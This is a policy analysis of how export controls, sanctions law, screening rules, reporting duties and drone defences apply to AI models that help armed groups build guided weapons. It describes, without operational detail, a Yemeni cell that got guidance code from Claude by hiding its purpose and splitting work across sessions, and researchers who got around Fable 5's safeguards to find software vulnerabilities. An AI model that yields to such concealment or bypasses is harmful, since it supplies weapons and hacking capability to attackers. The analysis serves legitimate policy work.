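Screening requires a developer to test a model before releasing the weights and to withhold it if it proves too dangerous. Because users can remove the safeguards, the developer has to remove them first for the test to be meaningful. OpenAI did so before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and released the original models after concluding that even this version fell short of its threshold for high risk.

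A similar test for guided weapons would need a threshold, which seems hard to set because so many legitimate users want help with flight code. A limit strict enough to exclude K3 might also exclude most good coding models. Screening therefore looks worthwhile for biology and cyberattacks, where it could stop a rare and very harmful release, but much less promising for guidance software. Governments could still use it to learn in advance which tasks a new model will enable armed groups to do, and so decide how to spend on jammers, interceptors and the policing of parts.

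## What do existing export and sanctions laws cover?

Governments restricted exports of missile software for decades before AI models could write it. Most export controls depend on what an item was designed for or how the recipient will use it, while sanctions and terrorism laws depend on who the recipient is. Export controls largely don't cover general-purpose AI, because it wasn't designed for missiles and its provider rarely knows what a user is building. Sanctions and terrorism laws apply to it more easily, but a provider can comply only if it can tell who its users are.

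### The missile list

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an understanding among 35 countries, including the United States and Russia, to limit the spread of missiles and large drones. It is not a treaty, but its members share a policy and a list of controlled items, which each country implements through its own laws, according to vLex's *Export administration regulations*. The strictest controls apply to rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. Looser controls apply to other systems with a range of at least 300 kilometres.

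The MTCR's control list, the *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024), explicitly covers guidance software. One entry is for software "specially designed or modified" to operate a guidance set, the unit that works out a missile's position and sends steering commands. The set only has to be accurate enough that half of the payloads land within a distance of the target equal to 3.33% of the missile's range. For a flight of 2,000 kilometres, the distance the Yemeni cell hoped to exceed, that is about 67 kilometres, so even mediocre guidance code could be covered. Other entries cover software that coordinates a missile's subsystems, combines its navigation sensors or simulates its flight.

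The regime also controls "technology", which includes technical assistance in the form of instruction, training, working knowledge and consulting. This describes what Claude gave the cell fairly well, although the drafters were presumably thinking of human engineers.

The definitions exclude most general-purpose software. Under the MTCR's wording, something is "specially designed" for a missile only if it has no other function or use. Claude and autopilots for survey drones have other uses, so neither qualifies. "Modified" is broader because it covers software that someone has deliberately changed to suit a purpose, even if it still suits others. A free autopilot could therefore become a controlled item once somebody adapts it to a large missile. The entry for simulation software omits "modified", so the cell's offline simulator would be covered only if it had no use except simulating such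 missiles.

The range threshold also excludes many of the weapons that armed groups can build. Most small attack drones can't fly 300 kilometres. The rocket that the cell launched may not be able to either, but Anthropic has not published its range. The list includes shorter-range autonomous drones if they can spray more than 20 litres of aerosol, presumably because of the risk of chemical and biological attacks.

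The list is slow to change. According to NTI, a US non-profit that works to reduce the threat from weapons of mass destruction, the 2024 update changed only a technical note about iron alloys. The members decide by consensus, so a new entry for AI would need Russia's agreement. Meanwhile, the United States has relaxed its own approach in some cases. Crowell & Moring's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)* describes a presidential memorandum of January 2025 that gave US agencies more flexibility in reviewing exports under the regime.

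### The exemption for public software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a similar understanding among 42 countries, again including Russia. It covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, so its lists matter more than the MTCR's for short-range weapons.

Both regimes exempt software that the public can easily get. Retail software qualifies if anyone can buy it, including online, and install it without much help from the supplier. Software in the public domain qualifies if its owner puts no restrictions other than copyright on passing it on.

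The European Union's dual-use list implements both regimes, according to Lexploria, an online legal database. The copy of the list on EU Monitor shows that the exemption overrides the software entries in every category, though retail software for information security stays controlled.

US dual-use law also exempts published software. Under eCFR's *Published*, part of the US government's online code of regulations, software qualifies once its owner has made it available to the public without restricting further distribution. Posting it on a public website is enough. ArduPilot clearly qualifies. Open-weight models very probably do too, although lawyers might argue that a licence limiting commercial resale restricts further distribution.

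The exemption covers more than software. *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, also leaves out patents, the results of fundamental research, and anything a university teaches in a catalogue course. A US university can therefore teach guidance theory to a foreign student without a dual-use licence. The exemption deliberately keeps general knowledge free, which benefits models trained on textbooks.

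Congress and regulators can keep files under control even after publication. Files that are ready to load into a machine to make a gun, for example, remain controlled after someone posts them online. In principle, the government could treat guidance code the same way. But a file for a gun part has only one use, and a rule broad enough to cover a rocket's flight code would probably also cover a delivery drone's.

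EU law also has a catch-all for items not on the list. An exporter that knows an item is for a missile capable of delivering weapons of mass destruction, or for certain military uses in an embargoed country, must tell the authorities, who decide whether the export needs permission. The EU's definition of an export includes making software or technology available electronically to someone outside the Union. That definition fits online services better than the US one does, but it still applies only if the user receives some software or technology.

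### US arms rules

The United States regulates weapons and dual-use goods separately. The State Department controls items on the US Munitions List, and exporters must check that list before the Commerce Department's rules. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), they should first look for an entry that names the item, then consider broader entries for things "specially designed" for weapons. The first category in eCFR's *The United States Munitions List*, firearms, includes a guidance-related entry for guns with automatic tracking or firing. A separate category covers rockets and missiles, including some that cannot fly 300 kilometres.

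The arms rules cover technical data and defence services as well as hardware. Technical data is roughly the non-public information needed to design, make or use a weapon, excluding general engineering principles that universities commonly teach. Defence services include helping a foreign person to design or use a weapon, and the rule on them can apply even if the helper uses only public information.

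An American engineer who fixed the Yemeni cell's guidance code without a licence would therefore almost certainly break the law. It is much less clear whether a company provides a defence service when its model writes the fix and no employee reads the exchange. No court seems to have decided the question. Civil penalties under the arms rules do not require intent, so under a broad reading a provider could be penalised for an answer it had tried to block, though a court might hesitate to go that far.

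### Dual-use rules and the test of knowledge

Most commercial software is not on any export control list, but US law can still require a licence for it. The end-use control in eCFR's *Restrictions on certain rocket systems* applies when an exporter knows that an item will help to design, build or operate a rocket or drone with a range of at least 300 kilometres in certain countries. BIS's *Country Groups* lists these countries, which include Yemen, Iran, China and Saudi Arabia.

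The rule also covers vehicles that aren't weapons, including space launchers and reconnaissance drones. An exporter that knows an item is for a rocket or drone in one of these countries needs a licence even if it can't determine the range. The missing range of the Yemeni rocket would therefore not exempt an exporter that knew about the rocket.

But the exporter has to know, and BIS defines knowledge to include "reason to know". Awareness of a high probability is enough, and regulators can infer that awareness if a company deliberately avoids finding out. The government can also remove any doubt by telling a company that a particular customer or item needs a licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce has used such "is informed" letters fairly regularly to restrict chip exports to China and does not publish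 them.

The rule has a large gap because it covers only items subject to the dual-use rules, which exclude published software. A developer who posts autopilot software online needs no licence, even if they know that armed groups download it.

A separate rule on services partly fills the gap. eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* bars American people and companies from performing, without a licence, any service they know may assist missile development in the listed countries. The government will refuse the licence if the help would make a material contribution. BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) traces the rule's authority to a 2018 law that covers the activities of Americans as well as their exports. The law firm BCLP notes in *Don't forget expansion under US export controls of restrictions on US persons* that the prohibition extends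 to items outside the dual-use rules, including foreign ones.

Of the dual-use rules, this one probably fits a hosted model best, because it doesn't require identifying an exported item. A US provider would struggle to argue that writing guidance code for a known missile programme was not a service. However, in a neighbouring rule BIS defines "missiles" as systems that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. If that definition applies here, the rule might cover the cell's planned ballistic missile but would not cover a small guided rocket.

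### Sanctions and terrorism law

The State Department designated the Houthis a foreign terrorist organisation in March 2025. An earlier designation, in January 2021, lasted about four weeks. US law makes it a serious crime to knowingly give such an organisation "material support", which includes services, training and expert advice. Prosecutors must prove that the provider knew the group was designated or engaged in terrorism, but not that the provider meant to help an attack.

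The ban on material support also covers nonmilitary help. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld the law as applied to Americans who wanted to teach designated groups to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. If that counts as material support, so does writing code for a Houthi survey drone. The overlap between civilian and military software, which complicates export controls, doesn't matter under this law.

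Separate Treasury Department sanctions generally forbid Americans to provide goods or services to designated terrorists. A company can face civil penalties even if it serves a designated group unknowingly. The rules generally exempt existing informational materials, such as books, but not material made to order. A model's answer to a specific request looks more like material made to order.

These laws apply to the Houthis and those acting for them, not to everyone who lives under their rule. A student in Sanaa who asks for help with a robotics project is not a designated terrorist. A missile engineer would also be hard to recognise, as Anthropic's refusal to name the group behind the cell suggests. Since the group's identity seems to have remained in doubt after an investigation, it would be hard to show that the company knew of a Houthi link while its model was answering.

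The courts have also been reluctant to hold companies liable for services they offer to everyone. In 2023, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim that Twitter and other platforms had aided an Islamic State attack by letting the group's supporters use them. That was a civil case under a different law, and it involved recommendation systems, which differ from engineering assistants. But the reasoning would help an AI provider that had no particular reason to suspect a user, especially if it had only released a model for anyone to download.

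In addition to US law, a UN arms embargo on the Houthis has been in place since 2015. It covers technical assistance and training related to military activity as well as arms. All member states have to enforce it, including China and France, where some of the leading open-weight developers are based. A government can enforce the embargo against a company that runs a model for customers, but it can do little about a copy on someone's own computer.

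### A request for flight-control code

If an engineer outside the United States asks a US-hosted model to adapt a free autopilot to a new flight computer, and the model returns a few hundred lines of code and an explanation, the provider may need an export licence. That depends on what the provider transferred, whether the material is on a control list or published, who exported it, and what the provider knew.

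When an engineer abroad gets code from an AI model hosted in the United States, the model stays in the country. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that a control on the model's weights would therefore not affect ordinary users. But the code has reached another country, and the Bureau of Industry and Security defines an export to include any transmission out of the United States. If the engineer were a foreign national living in Texas, the same answer could be a deemed export, which is the release of controlled source code or know-how to a foreigner inside the country.

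Lawyers disagree about how far this reasoning goes. Rozenshtein thinks a model's outputs arguably count as controlled technology, because the definition includes information needed to develop controlled items. He is more doubtful that access to the model alone does. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of US software over the internet, which is why the House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend them. The question became urgent that June, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two Claude models but did not publish its legal reasoning.

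Hoefer (2026) argues in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent by Blocking Mythos?* that the rules assume a distinct transfer of an identifiable item, and that a model anyone can call at any time fits them "awkwardly". That is true of access to a model but less so of the engineer's request, because a file of finished source code is an identifiable item and it moved from one party to another. An explanation of why a flight went wrong is harder to classify, although "technology" can include advice.

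The next test is whether the code is published or appears on a control list. The original autopilot is exempt because it is published. Only the engineer has the adapted version, so that exemption does not cover it, but it is probably unlisted unless the engineer is adapting it for a missile large enough to appear on a control list. If the model only repeated the autopilot's public documentation, its answer would probably be exempt. But models usually combine public knowledge with details the user supplies, and nobody has established how much new material it takes to lose the exemption.

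Who counts as the exporter is also uncertain. In a 2009 advisory opinion, the Commerce Department said that a company renting out computing power is not the exporter of what its customers produce with it. An AI provider could argue that it too only runs a machine on the customer's instructions. This argument is weaker for an AI provider because its model writes the code, while a server only stores it. The argument may be stronger if the engineer gets access through a reseller, since the provider then has no dealings with the engineer.

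The last answer, what the provider knew, can outweigh all the others. The table shows how US law would probably treat three versions of the request.

| What the provider knows | Missile end-use rule | Rule on services | Sanctions and terrorism law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user says the code is for a short-range survey drone, and nothing suggests otherwise | No licence needed | Does not apply | No crime, but possible civil penalties if the user works for a designated group |
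| The user mentions a rocket in Yemen but not its range | Licence needed, if the answer counts as an export | Applies if the rocket is big enough to count as a missile | Depends on signs of a link to the Houthis |
| The user works for the Houthis and wants code for a short-range survey drone | No licence needed | Does not apply | Forbidden |

A weapons maker will try to look like the user in the first row, as the Yemeni cell did by hiding its purpose and splitting its work across sessions. The law then does little to restrict the provider, even though the code may end up in a missile.

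It is unclear when a company that handles millions of conversations "knows" what is in one of them. In the invented example of a weapons classifier, only about 1% of alarms were correct, so one alarm would hardly show a high probability of weapons work. If a human reviewer read the session and found work on a missile, the company would clearly know, and it would have to stop helping or apply for a licence it would almost certainly not get.

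This gives companies a reason not to investigate their users, because investigating creates legal duties that a competitor can avoid by investigating less. The rule against deliberate ignorance limits that advantage, but a company that keeps no records for privacy reasons isn't necessarily trying to avoid learning about misuse. Anthropic chose to investigate and published its findings. If regulators punished it for answers its model gave before the ban, other companies would have good reason to investigate less closely.

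### Encryption in the 1990s

Until 1996, the United States treated strong encryption as a munition. Federal investigators pursued Phil Zimmermann, whose free email encryption program had spread abroad over the internet, but dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. That year the government moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's more lenient rules, and in 2000 it lifted most of the remaining restrictions.

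The dual-use rules still reflect the conflict. They do not cover a printed book of encryption source code, but they do cover the same code on a disk unless it meets special conditions for public release. Zimmermann's supporters exploited this difference by publishing his program as a book that readers could scan.

The controls also did lasting damage. US companies made versions of their products with weaker encryption for export, and some websites still supported that encryption long after the law changed. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could make browsers use it.

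Hoefer writes that the policy debates of that era established that governments can control intangible code. The regulations do cover it, but the constitutional question is less settled. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that source code is protected speech, but it did not decide whether the encryption rules were lawful. A licence requirement for publishing guidance code would very likely be challenged on the same free-speech grounds.

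An opinion article in Foreign Policy In Focus argues more broadly that governments can't embargo mathematics once it is public. This argument, like the R Street Institute's about chokepoints, applies much better to downloaded software than to hosted models.

### Intrusion software in 2013

In December 2013, the Wassenaar members agreed to control products that create or deliver "intrusion software", meaning programs that evade a computer's defences to take data or change how it runs. They wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. But professional security testers use similar tools, and the definitions covered much of their work. When the Commerce Department proposed a US version in 2015, security researchers and companies objected so strongly that the department withdrew it.

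The Wassenaar members kept the controls but narrowed them in 2017 to protect people who report software flaws or respond to attacks. The US version took effect in 2022, with a broad exception that lets many exports go ahead without a licence. According to the text printed alongside the Code of Federal Regulations' *Country Groups* (2024), the exception does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item to interfere with a system without its owner's permission.

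After more than eight years of work, the US rule relied heavily on what the exporter knows, because nobody could find a definition that separated attackers' tools from defenders'. A control on guidance software would probably end up relying on the exporter's knowledge too. Its drafters could exempt delivery, surveying and rescue work, but a weapons maker would claim to be doing one of these.

### Geospatial AI in 2020

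In January 2020 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export AI software for analysing geospatial imagery (pictures and measurements of the Earth's surface taken from above) to any destination except Canada. This requirement was the closest precedent for controlling AI used in targeting.

The department avoided the mistake of 2013 by defining the software very narrowly. The control covered only programs specially designed to train a particular type of neural network to find objects in such imagery, and only if they had every feature on a list that included a graphical interface for marking examples.

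Commerce placed the software in a temporary category that BIS uses while it decides whether an item needs a permanent listing. The department renewed the control in 2021 and 2022 while seeking agreement from other countries. Such classifications normally last at most three years, and no permanent or international control on the software appears to have followed.

The narrow wording excluded most mapping and satellite companies. It would also have excluded today's general-purpose models, which can mark targets in drone and satellite images but were not specially designed to do so.

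## What new controls have been tried or proposed?

Since 2025, the US government has tried to control AI models, the chips that run them and remote access to both. Other proposals would require companies to check their customers or report misuse, and diplomats are discussing rules for autonomous weapons. Most of these measures address worries about China or cyberattacks, so any effect on a group like the cell in northern Yemen would be largely accidental.

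| Measure | What it controls | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US rule of January 2025 | Copies of the most powerful closed models | Never enforced; formally repealed in November 2026 |
| US order of June 12, 2026 | Foreigners' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Lifted on June 30 |
| US rule of November 2026 | Use of advanced chips in foreign data centres by companies from China and other embargoed countries | In force since November 19 |
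| Remote Access Security Act | Foreign use of controlled US technology over the internet | Approved by the House in January 2026; apparently not law |
| Cloud Security Act | Voluntary reports by cloud companies about suspected misuse | Introduced in June 2026; apparently not law |
| UN instrument on autonomous weapons | Weapons that select and attack targets by themselves | Drafting due in 2027 and 2028 |

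### The 2025 rule on model weights

On January 13, 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, the Commerce Department announced the first US export control on AI models. According to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), the rule covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations. Regulators used the amount of computation as a rough proxy for what a model can do. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second would take about 3,000 years to reach that threshold, so only developers with thousands of chips could train a model that large.

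Sending such weights to any country required a licence. Companies from the United States and 18 close partners were exempt for most destinations, provided the recipient stored the weights securely. The exemption did not cover exports to countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran, for which the department would normally refuse a licence. Under the rule, the department also claimed authority over closed models that foreign companies trained on US-controlled chips.

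Published weights were exempt from licensing, as was any closed model less powerful than the best open one. Licensing a model achieves little if anyone can download it or a stronger one. But the exemption let armed groups keep downloading open models, and each stronger open release would exempt more closed models.

Companies had 120 days to comply, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. They never had to, because the Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, arguing that it "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security. US allies and the industry had also protested, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The department formally removed the entry for model weights in November 2026.

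There was still a reasonable case for the rule. Its security standards would have made closed models harder to steal, and a stolen copy would be as hard to recall as an open model. This protection matters most against states, which have the data centres to run a stolen model. The standards would have made no difference to the Yemeni cell, which received Claude's answers but never had its weights.

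### The order of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners who defend computer systems.

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the department told the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's other models were unaffected.

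The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. It could comply only by switching both models off for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not require it to cut off. It did so within hours.

The order's stated concern was hacking. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The public accounts of the order do not mention weapons guidance.

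The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI chief, said the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that finding, but it named the models, so others could try to repeat the test. The government has published neither its letter nor its evidence.

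The government restored access in stages. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, in a letter quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). The letter removed the licence requirement for a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The government lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to general use the next day.

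By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. It also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, so that officials could test both before release.

The government treated other companies more mildly. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Just Security found it unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic for an order, and reported that some observers suspected a link to the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

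Critics had good reason to dislike the method. Just Security calls the order's breadth unprecedented, and Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would "halt all new model deployments", because no developer can prevent every bypass. Because the letter was secret, other developers also have no standard to meet. The order's advantage was that it took a model away from hundreds of millions of people in an evening, when a new law would have taken months or years. That power could be valuable in a real emergency, and even Anthropic says governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process.

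The order would not have stopped the Yemeni cell's work, because the cell used other Claude models. A similar order based on cyber capability could easily miss the models most useful for weapons. In Anthropic's simulated drone strikes, Opus 5 hit twice as many vehicles as Mythos 5, the version with fewer cyber safeguards.

### Legally required customer checks

A company that doesn't know who its customers are can't easily obey an order to deny foreigners access. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal checks on users' nationality.

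Commerce had already proposed a rule in January 2024 for US cloud companies, which rent out computing power. It would have required them to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained a large AI model that could be used in cyberattacks. The department appears never to have finalized the rule. The rule dealt with customers who run their own software on rented computers, so it might not have covered a company that only sells answers from its own model.

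The November 2026 rule requires checks, mainly on ownership. Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must investigate whether their customers are owned, directly or indirectly, by someone in an embargoed country. The government has in mind customers such as a Singapore shell company with a Chinese parent. The checks would probably miss most missile engineers, since few would appear in a company register.

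A law could require every provider of hosted models in a country to ask customers for the same identity documents and check their names against sanctions lists, as banks already do. Careful companies would then not lose customers to lax ones. The main objection is the loss of privacy. A narrower law could reduce that loss by exempting most people and requiring documents only from customers who use coding agents heavily or whose requests repeatedly set off a weapons classifier.

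Such a law would apply only to providers in its jurisdiction. China already requires hosted services to tie accounts to a real identity, but open-weight models make it easy to start a hosting business somewhere with no such rule.

This is one of the few proposals that would have applied directly to the Yemeni cell. Finding suitable documents might have taken its members days or weeks, and a borrowed passport could have given investigators a lead. A determined group with state connections would probably have found documents anyway. Reddie has a broader concern that such rules make private companies the gatekeepers of strategic technology, though their commercial incentives may not match the public interest.

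### Chips and remote access to them

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies could still rent the same chips from data centres in countries such as Malaysia, because renters never take possession of the hardware. A January 2025 rule was meant to stop this, but the Trump administration shelved it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips to get a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to supply significant computing power to companies based in embargoed countries or Macau. A data centre that begins such a service after receiving its chips also needs a licence. Data centres already providing it have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. The rule exempts software that recommends products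 or posts on shopping sites and social media.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the government sees a high risk that someone will pass them on. Companies with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the exporter files reports.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. "Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving the former chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips.

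"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common model from 2022. Morrison Foerster notes that the limit can apply to several data centres together if they share work as a single system, so operators can't avoid it just by splitting a customer's work between two buildings.

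The limit makes sense for a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from training large models. An armed group would need far less, because the handful of chips that can run Amazon's open-weight Ergo model amount to at most a few per cent of the limit. The rule also applies only to companies from embargoed countries, and Yemen was not among the countries Gibson Dunn listed in January 2025.

Chip controls could affect armed groups indirectly, by slowing the Chinese developers who publish many of the best open-weight models. If the next Kimi model is a year late or less capable, the free coding help available to a weapons workshop will improve later or by less. The effect is likely to be modest, because US and French companies also release open models and nobody can withdraw those already published. Critics often object that chip controls encourage China to build its own chips faster. Supporters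 answer that China would do this anyway, and that a few years' delay is worth having.

Part of the bureau's official reasoning is that foreign powers might use the chips to develop "advanced conventional weapons." The bureau is taking public comments until January 19, 2027, and may change the rule afterwards.

A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department clear power to regulate how foreigners use controlled US technology over the internet. Because the November rule removed closed models such as Claude from the control list, the act would probably cover rented chips but not those models. If the department listed them again, the act would allow a more orderly version of the June order. Other bills would require advanced chips to report their location, which might expose smuggling but would not show what a chip was computing.

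### Small computers and drone parts

None of these chip rules covers the computers inside most guided weapons. Data-centre chips are far too large and use far too much power for a drone. The Russian V2U drone carries a small Nvidia module of a kind sold to robotics companies and students, and the Yemeni cell used a flight computer about as powerful as a phone.

Since 2022, Western governments have tried to keep ordinary electronics away from the Russian arms industry. The United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan maintain a common list of about 50 categories of goods that Russia especially wants for weapons, many of them everyday chips and connectors. EU companies that sell the most sensitive goods must include a ban on resale to Russia in their contracts with most foreign buyers. China, which makes most of the world's small drones, has required export licences for certain drone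 engines, cameras and other parts since 2023, and bans exports of civilian drones for military use.

The American parts in recovered Russian drones show that these controls are often evaded. The controls probably still raise prices, cause delays and force buyers to accept unreliable substitutes, as their defenders argue, but an extra $100 matters little in a weapon that can destroy a tank. Tighter limits would also mainly affect civilian buyers, since hobbyists, schools and factories use the same small computers.

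Controls work better on parts with few civilian buyers, such as large rocket motors, high-grade gyroscopes and heat-shield materials for hypersonic vehicles, because a seller can realistically ask each customer how they will use them. In Yemen, restricting phone-class computers would have achieved almost nothing because every market sells phones. Interceptions of smuggled missile parts at sea were a more serious obstacle to the cell's planned ballistic missile if, like most Houthi missiles, it depended on imports.

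### How a Russian buyer sought restricted goods

One of Anthropic's September 2026 cases shows how goods can get past export controls even when no seller knowingly breaks the law. Anthropic says the user, whom it calls GTG-27006, identified themselves as a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau.

The manager wanted German-made magnetometers, several thousand wafers for spacecraft solar cells, and oxygen systems for aircrews. The suppliers and distributors were in China. Claude helped find potential intermediaries, drafted requests for quotes in English, Chinese and Russian, and compared prices for roughly 40 items per tender. The emails described the buyer vaguely, as someone working for a research organisation, but asked for delivery to Russia.

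Under European export controls, a manufacturer is expected to consider who will use its product. A German company that sells to a distributor in China may check honestly and find nothing wrong. The distributor may know where the goods are going, but it has no German licence to lose. A customs officer sees one box of sensors with an innocent description. Each has only part of the information needed to recognise the purchase as illegal.

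Claude, by contrast, had almost all of it, including the manager's references to contracts with Russian defence customers. Anthropic's investigators, unlike any single supplier, could therefore compare the story told to suppliers with the one told inside the bureau.

The case does not prove that AI is helping more restricted goods get past sanctions. Sanctions evaders managed with spreadsheets and email before chatbots, and the manager was already using an import chain. Claude mostly saved clerical labour. Anthropic does not say whether the magnetometers reached Russia, and it could not confirm that every order had a military or government customer. One of the manager's contracts was for a Russian National Guard hospital.

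Governments can respond by putting more duties on distributors, checking a sample of deliveries after arrival, or punishing intermediaries in third countries. Punishing intermediaries has some effect because a Hong Kong trading company may value access to US dollars more than it values one Russian customer. But a new trading company is cheap to register, so enforcement tends to lag behind. Governments could instead get information from the few companies that can see the whole purchase, which may now include AI providers.

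### Required reports of misuse

Anthropic told governments and other companies about the Yemeni cell, but no US law seems to have required it to. Another provider could have closed the accounts without telling anyone, or left them open.

Some AI laws already require developers to report serious incidents, though not specifically the use of their models for weapons guidance. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days. These include loss of control of a model and actual harm from a catastrophic risk, which covers help with biological or nuclear weapons but not ordinary rockets. The European Union requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A failed missile test that injured nobody would probably not count under either law.

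Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act on June 26, 2026. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Gottheimer said it would give them "the legal clarity they need" to do so. This would help companies that might fear a customer will sue over a report, but it would do nothing about companies that choose not to look for misuse.

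After the June order, Anthropic voluntarily promised to notify officials quickly about significant patterns of misuse and to show them its threat reports before publication.

A mandatory reporting system could borrow from other industries. Sellers of chemicals in the EU must report suspicious purchases of certain ingredients for explosives within 24 hours, even though most buyers use these ingredients for cleaning or farming. US banks must report suspicious transactions, and the law protects them from lawsuits by the customers they report. An AI provider would need similar protection, because each report would otherwise be an admission that it had helped a weapons maker.

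If providers had to send every alarm from a weapons classifier to the police, officers would spend their time reading about harmless projects such as delivery drones, and innocent engineers would end up in government files. A better rule would require a report only after a human reviewer had examined the account and found strong signs of weapons work. It would also have to require providers to investigate alarms, since they could otherwise avoid reporting by not reviewing accounts.

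A reporting law might have changed only the timing in the Yemeni case, but it would be more useful in others. Governments could learn how weapons makers use other companies' models, a subject the public knows almost nothing about. They could also recognize when a user banned by one provider becomes a customer of another. A common standard would also keep a company that discloses misuse from looking worse than competitors that don't.

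### Defence against drones as an alternative

All these measures try to deny weapons makers something they need. Governments can also assume that some weapons makers will get it anyway, and spend the money on stopping what they launch. Radar can detect a drone regardless of who wrote its code, and a net works equally well whether the drone uses a free autopilot, a stolen vision model or a human pilot.

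Ukraine has gone furthest in defending against drones, with jammers, nets over roads, mobile gun crews and cheap interceptor drones. Other governments are following. In October 2025 the European Commission proposed a drone defence system that would have its first capabilities by the end of 2026 and be fully operational a year later. In the United States, only a few federal agencies could legally bring down a drone until a December 2025 law extended that power to trained state and local police. The change is sensible because police are likely to reach a stadium before the army does.

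Jamming is less useful against drones with terminal guidance, so defenders have to destroy or block them, or hide the target. Ukraine's interceptors increasingly use AI guidance too, so restricting such software could also weaken defenses against drones. For example, a classifier that blocked all code for hitting a moving object would also block code for interceptors that protect a power station.

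The usual objection to drone defences is their cost. In the Red Sea, the US Navy fired missiles worth about $2 million each at some Houthi drones that cost a tiny fraction of that. Interceptor drones at a few thousand dollars apiece have narrowed the gap considerably. But a country can't place them around every market, school and bus station, and an attacker can choose one that is unprotected. Defence is therefore most practical for military bases, airports and power plants. The poorest armies may be able to afford only nets, shelters and better lookouts, which could have helped the Nigerian soldiers at Wajiroko.

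Defence is also the only one of these approaches that would clearly still matter in Yemen after the bans, because the cell had its own simulator and presumably its code. How hard defence would be depends on which weapon the cell finishes. Protecting a base against a short-range guided rocket is feasible, though expensive. Stopping a ballistic missile that flies 2,000 kilometres requires interceptors that cost millions of dollars each and that only a few countries own. A working hypersonic glide vehicle would be even harder to stop.

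### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The main international talks on weapons that choose their own targets have gone on for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. In August 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, renewed their call for binding rules "with even greater urgency". ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* reports that they saw a review conference in November as the clearest available path to such rules.

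Support looked broad in the weeks before the conference. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons on October 29. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru had proposed 15 days of treaty negotiations in each of the next two years, with a draft finished by 2028. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted 25 days and a draft in 2027.

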